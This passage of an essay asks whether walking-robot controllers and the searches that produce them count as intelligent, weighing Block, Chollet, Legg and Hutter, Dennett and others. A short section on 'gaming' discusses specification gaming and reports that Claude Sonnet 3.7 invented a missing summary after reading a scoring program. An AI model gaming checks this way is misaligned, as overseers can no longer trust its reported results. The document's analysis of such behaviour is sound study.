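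Retraining a controller on the attacks that defeat it helps, but the evidence is mixed on how much. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the blocker on the ground, it learned to beat that blocker, but a new search found another that could defeat it. The new blocker won by getting in the runner's way, which is closer to what a blocker is meant to do. Shi and colleagues had more success with the underground robot. They replaced 5% of the random disturbances in its training with learned attacks, and new attackers could not topple it even with orientation errors of 5 degrees. It followed speed commands about as well as before. In their simpler experiment, though, a controller retrained against pushes from one side soon fell to pushes from the other. A failed attack doesn't prove that a controller has no weakness, because the attacker may have needed more training or a different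 kind of error to work with.

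## The argument over whether these solutions show intelligence

Most people would probably call a robot that finds a new way to walk after losing a leg more intelligent than a tower that falls over, but they would find it harder to define intelligence. Chollet (2019) notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that in 1986 two dozen prominent psychologists each gave a somewhat different definition. People who argue about walking controllers often agree on what the controllers can do, but disagree about which abilities count as intelligence and whether to attribute it to the controller or to the search that produced it.

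### Stored answers and bought skills

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation with anyone. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and record those in which one side's replies make sense. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine answers as sensibly as a person, but Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", because all it does is look up lines. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent, in the sense of showing any ability to think or reason, depends partly on how the system produces it.

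The argument also applies to robots. Sense organs can pass on only a finite number of distinguishable signals in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a response to every possible sequence of them. The result would be an unintelligent robot that acted in every situation just as a person would.

Nobody could build such a machine, because by Block's rough count it would need to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

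Real walking controllers calculate their responses instead of looking them up in a table of this kind. Gymnasium's humanoid controller receives 348 numbers at each step, so a table that distinguished only ten values of each would need 10³⁴⁸ entries. Block reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to define intelligence as responding sensibly without letting the amount of computing explode. Block answered that this concedes his argument, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. The condition would also do little to settle whether walking controllers are intelligent, because the ones that Solomon and colleagues evolved meet it too, and they only multiply and add.

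Another objection is that Block's reasoning would deny intelligence to every machine, because people program them all. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if their parents did a lot to produce it. The list machine is different because a programmer thought of every pun it makes. By that test, a surprising gait such as walking on the elbows does not belong to the programmers, because nobody on Cully's team thought of it before the search found it.

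But Block adds in a note that the list machine would be no smarter if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. It is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, whether or not anyone designed it. Block calls the missing quality "richness", suggests that it may involve general principles of problem solving and learning, and admits to being unable to say much more. A ten-neuron network that cannot sense the ground probably lacks richness on any reading. Cully's six-legged robot is closer to the list machine in that it chooses from about 13,000 stored gaits, but it also measures how well each choice works and revises its predictions.

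The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that a lookup table could be intelligent. If researchers wrote a program that modeled a human mind, another program could automatically convert it into a table that gives the same replies. If the original was intelligent, McDermott sees no reason to deny that the table is too. The table merely has a shorter lifespan, because it covers only an hour of conversation. This argument does not show that a simple walker is intelligent, because the converted table has only the intelligence of the program it came from. However, it is a problem for anyone who would call LocoFormer intelligent but not a table that produced the same movements.

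*Behaviorism and psychologism* makes another argument against Block, that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence and its internal processes do not. The practical difference is small for walking robots, because their behaviour does reveal a lack of intelligence when conditions change enough, as with the runner that fell over when faced with an opponent lying on the ground.

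Chollet reaches a conclusion similar to Block's from a different starting point. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ question and writes it into a program, the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. The intelligence was in the engineer, who could have solved many other problems. Training a program on data does not necessarily change this. Given unlimited data, a program can "solve" any video game by storing a huge table of situations, each with a suitable action, and always using the nearest match, although it barely generalises.

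Chollet says that developers can give a system skill by supplying prior knowledge or data. The designers of walking robots supply both. Joint limits, springs and rewards for footfalls encode prior knowledge, and thousands of simulated copies of the robot running in parallel provide the data.

People are usually right when they infer intelligence from each other's skill. Chollet explains that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine may have acquired the skill another way. The same caution applies to Sims's towers. A person would have had to think about the rules to propose winning a speed contest by being tall and falling over, but the towers did no such thinking.

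### Intelligence as learning quickly

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from both. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition. This fits a common intuition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that people more often call children gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts.

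The correction for prior knowledge in Chollet's definition matters a great deal for walkers. The MIT biped, for example, learned quickly with a body that could already walk down a ramp. The definition gives no practical way to measure how much the robot's curved feet contributed to its walking.

In Chollet's scheme, the training algorithm is the "intelligent system", and the trained network is only a "skill program" that it produces. The question of intelligence therefore applies to the algorithm, not to the trained walking controller. LocoFormer is harder to classify. Its weights stay fixed after training, which makes it a skill program, and Chollet allows such programs a working memory. But if learning to move each new body counts as a separate task, the network and its memory together act as an intelligent system, because they turn a few seconds of experience into a skill.

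*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) objects that Chollet's definition gives fixed controllers too little credit. The paper also measures efficiency, as the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates in learning. This number is zero once a system stops learning, but the paper says that means no current acquisition efficiency, "not zero intelligence", because what the system already holds and how it behaves still count. Chollet would presumably answer that what the system holds is skill, the result of an intelligent process. The two sides agree on the facts about a frozen walker but disagree about which quantity to call intelligence.

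Chollet tests his definition of intelligence as efficient learning with abstract puzzles that people find easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. The definition is wider than the test and can apply to motor skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

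Some theorists who start from living things think that something larger is missing. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a machine can learn the skills in a fixed test without having to keep itself going or to work out what its tasks are. Its proposed measure multiplies Chollet's kind of efficiency by a term for survival:

score = average viability × skill gained ÷ (cost of data + energy + development + time)

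Viability measures how well a system maintains the conditions for its own existence. No walking robot described so far maintains these conditions itself, since people charge it, repair it and choose its tasks. This may be a good reason to think that robots lack something animals have, but it is a weaker reason to call the missing thing intelligence, because a bacterium maintains itself very well.

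### Competence without comprehension

Dennett (2018, *Comment to Clatterbuck*) writes that nature is full of "competence without comprehension", and that comprehension is almost always optional. Termites and neurons do useful things without understanding what they are part of. Dennett therefore recommends assuming at first that an animal lacks human-level comprehension, even if it is a chimpanzee behaving much as a person would. The same starting assumption seems reasonable for walking controllers, which have far less in common with people than chimpanzees do.

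Dennett holds that comprehension is partial and variable even in people, and that it comes after competence, rather than being a mysterious extra that some creatures have and others lack. Children use words before they notice that they are using them, and their understanding grows out of the practice. So his distinction between competence and comprehension rules out inferring understanding from skilled walking, but it doesn't imply that a controller could never understand anything.

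In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett praised the competence of simple trained networks. He listed the control of locomotion among the jobs they do wonderfully well, and described them as compact, robust and tolerant of faults. He also held that bodies contain information that never has to reach the brain, just as a bird's wing embodies information about the air. McGeer's unpowered walkers fit that description, because their leg lengths and round feet suit a certain slope that no part of the machine represents.

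### Definitions that let simple controllers in

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that could cover people, dogs, flies and robots. They reduced about 70 earlier definitions to one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version adds up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

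intelligence of π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the controller, V(π, μ) is the average total reward it earns in environment μ, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments have more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

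The formula measures intelligence by degree. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the formula covers everything from the simplest reactive agents to a theoretical agent that does as well as any general agent can. A walking controller would therefore have some intelligence, though very little. The formula also does not depend on what the designer intended. In Sims's environment, falling over earned the most reward, so the falling tower gets the top score there, as a good walker would if the reward had favoured walking.

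It gets those marks in only one environment, which Legg and Hutter think is not enough. Their shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describes intelligence as the ability to deal with a range of possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate, rather than with "one fixed and known environment".

A practical objection is that nobody can calculate the sum, because it covers infinitely many environments and no program can find K in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* accepts that the formula is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Chollet also rejects the single scale. Anyone designing a test has to choose a range of tasks, and Chollet thinks the tasks people care about are the only range we can sensibly use for now. Legg and Hutter avoided that choice because tests devised by people tend to favour human senses and motives. Rats, for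 example, learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses.

Legg and Hutter also describe a difficulty with testing animals that applies to walking controllers. An experimenter can't tell a rat its goal and has to reward the right behaviour instead, so the rat must work out what the task is as well as solve it. A poor result therefore has two possible explanations. When a controller trained with a height bonus stands still, it may have failed to learn to walk, or it may have found that standing is rewarded.

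In his 1991 essay *Intelligence without representation*, Rodney Brooks argued for building intelligent machines by connecting sensing directly to action, in layers. Many AI researchers thought that such a machine first had to build an internal model of the world and then reason about it. Brooks cited evolution's timetable as support for his approach. Sensing and moving took most of the history of life to develop. Reasoning and language appeared very late, which suggests that they were comparatively easy to develop once animals could sense and move. On this view, walking is a hard and central part of intelligence.

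McGeer's machine has no internal model either, so the lack of one cannot be what makes a robot intelligent. Brooks also required a creature to cope robustly with a changing environment and juggle several goals. Reil and Husbands's biped could not sense any change and had one goal, so it would not qualify. A robot that feels its way over rough ground comes closer. But Brooks's approach explains walking better than planning a journey, which involves things the robot cannot yet sense. A robot that has to fetch a tool from another room needs some information about that room, and the theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that agents with many long-range goals cannot do without such information.

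### Prediction, and the same goal by different means

The biologist and physicist Christoph Adami wrote a comment in *Nature* on the six-legged robot. *Robots with instincts* (Adami, 2015) starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to predict the future, and that a system is more intelligent the further ahead it can predict accurately. By this definition, even simple organisms have some intelligence. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* predicts where it must move to find more sugar, and squirrels store nuts for the winter. People can predict the movements of the planets millions of years ahead.

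The robot makes predictions in this sense, because it estimates how fast an untried gait will be over the next few seconds. Adami nevertheless does not call it intelligent without qualification. Adami writes that the robot finds its new gait "as if by instinct", that true robot intelligence "still eludes us", and that the method will probably not scale up to planning in uncertain surroundings, because the researchers designed the selection procedure by hand. Adami puts more hope in evolution, which had also produced the robot's map of gaits.

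Prediction alone seems too generous a test of intelligence. A short program can predict planetary orbits thousands of years ahead and do nothing else. Adami's fuller statement excludes such a program, because it says that accurate prediction in complex environments requires experience, an understanding of how the world works, and an ability to judge one's own actions in the context of what others do. The six-legged robot's map counts as experience, but asking whether the robot understands how the world works amounts to asking again whether it is intelligent.

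The biologist Michael Levin, who studies problem solving in cells and tissues, follows the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. James contrasted iron filings, which press for ever against a card placed between them and a magnet, with Romeo, who climbs or goes round a wall built between him and Juliet.

By this test the falling tower is like the filings, because it will lean on a wall that is in its way. The six-legged robot, by contrast, finds another gait when it loses a leg, and LocoFormer begins to step when somebody locks its wheels. The definition is easy to apply to a worm or a robot because it doesn't depend on what happens inside. However, it assumes that the system has a goal. Cully's team chose speed as what the robot should maximise, so someone might reasonably say that the goal is the team's and the robot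 finds a way to reach it.

In 2025 Robert Chis-Ciure and Levin turned the idea into a measure of search efficiency:

K = log₁₀ (cost of a random search ÷ cost of the system's own search)

This K is unrelated to Legg and Hutter's. A value of 1 means the system finds its solution ten times more efficiently than blind search. An amoeba following a chemical trail is estimated to do so about a hundred times more efficiently, which gives a K of about 2.

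The six-legged robot shows how much K depends on which trials are counted. With one leg missing in simulation, the full method found a much faster gait in 17 trials than a search without the map found in 150. If blind search does no better than the search without the map, K is at least log₁₀(150 ÷ 17), or about 0.9. But the map took 40 million simulated trials to build. Counting them could make K far lower, though nobody measured how long a blind search would need to reach the same speed. One could also divide these trials among all the injuries the robot might ever suffer. Animals raise the same problem, because their reflexes took millions of years to evolve and biologists do not usually count that evolution as part of an individual's search.

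### Where the trial and error takes place

Dennett sorted creatures by where they do their trial and error. A Darwinian creature has a fixed design, and its species improves because the badly designed die. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries out actions during its life and repeats those that bring a reward. A Popperian creature tests actions in some kind of inner environment and discards the bad ones before attempting them. The philosopher Karl Popper said this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett added Gregorian creatures, which use language and other tools to borrow what others have found out, but no walking controller does that.

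Sims's towers and Reil and Husbands's bipeds are Darwinian in Dennett's sense. Each body runs a fixed controller, and selection changes the population. The MIT biped was Skinnerian when it adjusted its 35 numbers while walking. Most modern controllers learn in a Skinnerian way and then stop learning, so the deployed robot has fixed habits, like a Darwinian creature. Dennett agrees with Skinner that it matters little how much selection builds in and how much experience adds.

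The six-legged robot goes further. It tries gaits on the real floor, which is Skinnerian, but it also uses a map of simulated results to reject most gaits without trying them. The researchers ran the simulations on another computer before the injury, so a sceptic could say that the robot imagines nothing. But Dennett's account does not require the creature to do the work itself. The creature may inherit or learn the information, which need not be a replica of the world. In his example, trainee pilots use Popper's trick whether they practise in a flight simulator or only read a book about what can go wrong.

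The inner environment must be accurate, however. In Ha and Schmidhuber's learned copy of Doom, strategies that would have failed in the real game succeeded. The search tests movements in a simulator so that real robots do not have to fall. Every simulator exploit, such as a twitching swimmer, is a bad hypothesis that passes this test because the simulator is inaccurate.

LocoFormer is harder to classify. It learns within seconds, but after training it receives no reward, so it is not plainly Skinnerian. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, adds a stage called Humean creatures, which learn that one event predicts another without being rewarded for an action, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. LocoFormer may do something similar when it learns which movements follow from which commands. Godfrey-Smith reports that many specialists find this kind of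 learning very hard to distinguish from the Skinnerian kind in experiments, even with nematode worms. Distinguishing them would probably be no easier in a neural network, although researchers can at least read and alter a network's memory.

Dennett's sequence of four creatures can be misread as a scale of intelligence. Godfrey-Smith reports that the psychologists Russell Gray and Alex Taylor worried about this, because evolution is a branching tree, not a ladder. Godfrey-Smith also treats the categories as nested, so a Skinnerian creature is still a Darwinian one. Dennett calls all four creatures deliberate caricatures. The categories help describe what kind of learning a robot does, but a frozen controller with good habits may walk much better than one that is still learning.

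### Whether the search is creative

Lehman and colleagues call evolution creative, using a common definition from creativity research under which a product is creative if it is original and effective. The definition does not require foresight or intention. The researchers argue that it would be parochial to deny evolution the label when a human inventor would be called creative for the same product.

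The usual reply is that the search invented nothing and the observer had overlooked part of the space, since every controller a search can reach already exists as a combination of numbers that the program could have tried at any time. But every possible sentence also exists in advance as a combination of letters, and people still call some writers original. A stronger claim is that the programmer therefore put the solution there. Lehman and colleagues answer that, for many programs, nobody can predict the result without running them, so writing the search is not the same as knowing what it will find.

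It is more useful to ask how hard people had already looked for solutions. Dharna and colleagues describe the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, in which AlphaGo played on the fifth line a type of move that players learn to use only on the third or fourth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move was strong and has since become part of what players know. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered standard corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some for patterns of its own. David Silver of DeepMind calls the learning process creative because it accumulates millions of tiny discoveries.

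Go players had searched their game for a long time, so a good move they had missed added to human knowledge. By contrast, hardly anyone had thought about how to get a high average speed from Sims's creatures over ten seconds. Sims did not expect the tower, so it was original in that sense, but people have always known that tall things fall over. It was effective as measured by the score but useless for Sims's purpose, so whether it meets the definition depends on whose purpose counts.

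The definition also leaves out how the product came about. A lucky random draw could be original and effective, but many people would hesitate to call it creative. This applies Block's point about the list machine to invention. In Cully's experiment, random draws alone produced many kinds of gait, but only the search produced the fastest ones. Someone convinced by Silver's account would credit the search with the gaits' speed but not their variety.

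Others object that trial and error is too stupid a process to count as intelligent, however good its results. Dennett argued against this in a 1974 lecture. A theory that explains intelligence by pointing to something intelligent inside has explained nothing, so a complete theory must end in processes that are not intelligent. Dennett thought these had to include some version of the law of effect, the rule that creatures repeat actions that bring a reward. As Godfrey-Smith summarises the view, every adaptive improvement must ultimately depend on a process that generates options and tests them. If that is right, human invention also rests on trial and error, so a search can't be denied creativity just because it is a search. But the argument doesn't show that a search is intelligent, because most of the processes that make up intelligence may be too simple to be intelligent themselves.

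### Whether evolution can learn

Richard Watson, who had worked on the light-seeking robots, went further. In a 2016 paper with the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, he argued that evolution by natural selection can learn, in the technical sense used in computer science. Watson's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* explains the idea for general readers.

Evolution can change the kinds of variation it has to work with. Suppose an animal would do better with longer legs, but only if all four grow together. If each leg varies independently and one in a hundred offspring has the right change in any given leg, only one in a hundred million has it in all four. If some gene affects all the legs, one in a hundred offspring has all four changes. The numbers are invented, but the example of limbs that vary separately or together is Watson's. Connections between genes determine which traits vary together,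 and natural selection acts on those connections.

Watson reports from computer models that selection changes the connections between genes in the same direction as learning changes those in a neural network. Learning strengthens the links that lead to reward, and selection strengthens those that lead to more offspring. Past selection can therefore make some future problems easy, as practice does for a learner. Watson concludes that evolution may have started out blind but has become smarter with experience.

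One objection to calling evolution smart is that selection favours what is useful now and cannot prepare for the future. Watson agrees that evolution does not think ahead but answers that neural networks don't either, and that they do well on new problems because these resemble old ones. This is a reasonable answer, but it limits the claim, because what evolution has learned will not help, and may get in the way, if the next environment has nothing in common with earlier ones. One can also accept the comparison and still not call evolution smart, since plenty of learning algorithms are not intelligent by Block's standard or by Dennett's. Chollet, however, writes that evolution and markets match widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people leave them out simply because they are not human-like enough.

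Watson's argument also applies to only some of the searches in the walking literature. Reil and Husbands's program changed each number separately, in networks with a fixed layout. It had no way to make some kinds of change more likely than others, and no earlier problems to learn from. In Sims's system, several limbs could share one description, and evolution could alter which limbs shared it. That search could at least have learned to change legs together, though Sims did not test whether it got better at new tasks. This would be easy to test by evolving creatures on a series of related tasks and checking whether later tasks took fewer generations than they take from a fresh start.

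### The word "gaming"

Researchers describe these cases in words that imply intent, which tilts the argument toward intelligence. They write that a search cheats, hacks its reward, exploits a loophole or games the specification. Lehman and colleagues describe evolution as "outsmarting" researchers, though they put the word in quotation marks, and compare it to a genie that grants wishes literally. Dharna and colleagues write that AI can violate the spirit of a task. A person who games a rule knows the rule and its purpose and decides to get around it, but nobody has shown that a walking controller does any of these things.

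Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The only intention in this definition is the designer's, but the word "gaming" seems to imply a player. Someone who hears that a simulated body "cheated" may conclude that it is clever because of how the result was described, not because of what the experiment showed.

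*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI alignment researcher Alexander Turner, makes a related point. Turner argues that reward is a tool for shaping an agent and, contrary to a common assumption, need not become something the agent wants. When a reward follows an action, the algorithm strengthens whatever computation produced the action. This doesn't require the agent to represent reward, let alone pursue it. The essay concerns advanced agents, but its argument fits walkers particularly well, because neither Reil and Husbands's network nor Gymnasium's humanoid controller receives its score as an input. A walker that somersaults for distance has no access to the distance, so saying that it wants a high score misdescribes the mechanism.

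A critic can answer that the search as a whole does optimize for the score. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the highest-scoring controllers regardless of their internal workings, so the controllers it produces tend to behave as if they wanted reward. This is true, and it explains why predicting that "the agent will do whatever scores best" often works for walkers. Sims's towers, for example, are as tall as one would expect from creatures that wanted a high average speed. But the prediction describes the selection process, and it can fail for an individual controller in new conditions. A controller that was only shaped by reward will continue its habits instead of looking for a better way to get reward, as a reward-seeking one would.

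Turner's argument does not rule out that a trained system could come to pursue its score, and language models are plausible candidates. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had read the scoring program when it invented the missing summary, and the task made clear what the user wanted. "Gaming" is a more natural word for this behavior, although it is unclear whether the model intended anything or had learned a habit of satisfying visible checks.

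Chollet uses a more neutral word, saying that any process that optimises for one measure will tend to take "shortcuts", whether it is an algorithm adjusting a network or a team of human researchers. The word does not imply that whatever takes the shortcut knows it is one. It is also compatible with the simplest account of Sims's creatures, in which Sims wrote a score that rewarded falling and the search found creatures that scored well by falling.

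### Three systems under each definition

The table applies the main definitions to a falling tower, Cully's six-legged robot and LocoFormer. The six-legged robot's column covers the whole system, including its map and selection procedure, because each of its gaits is a fixed pattern.

| Definition | Falling tower | Six-legged robot | LocoFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves goals in many environments | Barely: one goal in one setting | A little: one goal, with several kinds of damage | More: many bodies and rough ground, but only locomotion |
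| Acquires new skills efficiently | No: only the search learned | Recovers in about eight trials, after 40 million simulated ones | Adapts in seconds, after training on about 100,000 bodies |
| Has processing rich enough to count as thought | No | Probably not: stored gaits and a fixed selection rule | Unknown: nobody has analysed its memory |
| Copes with a changing world without a central model | No | Partly: it reacts by changing gait, using a stored map | Yes for changes to its body; it may or may not contain a model |
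| Predicts the future | No | Yes: the speed of untried gaits over a few seconds | Possibly: how its body will respond |
| Reaches the same goal by different means | No | Yes, though the team set the goal | Yes, though the operator sets the goal |
| Learns while maintaining itself | No | No | No |
| Place on Dennett's ladder | Darwinian | Skinnerian, with a Popperian filter | Learns during its life; whether it tests options internally is unknown |
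| Is original and effective | Effective by the score, not for Sims's purpose | Yes: fast gaits that nobody had designed | Yes: movements that were not in its training |
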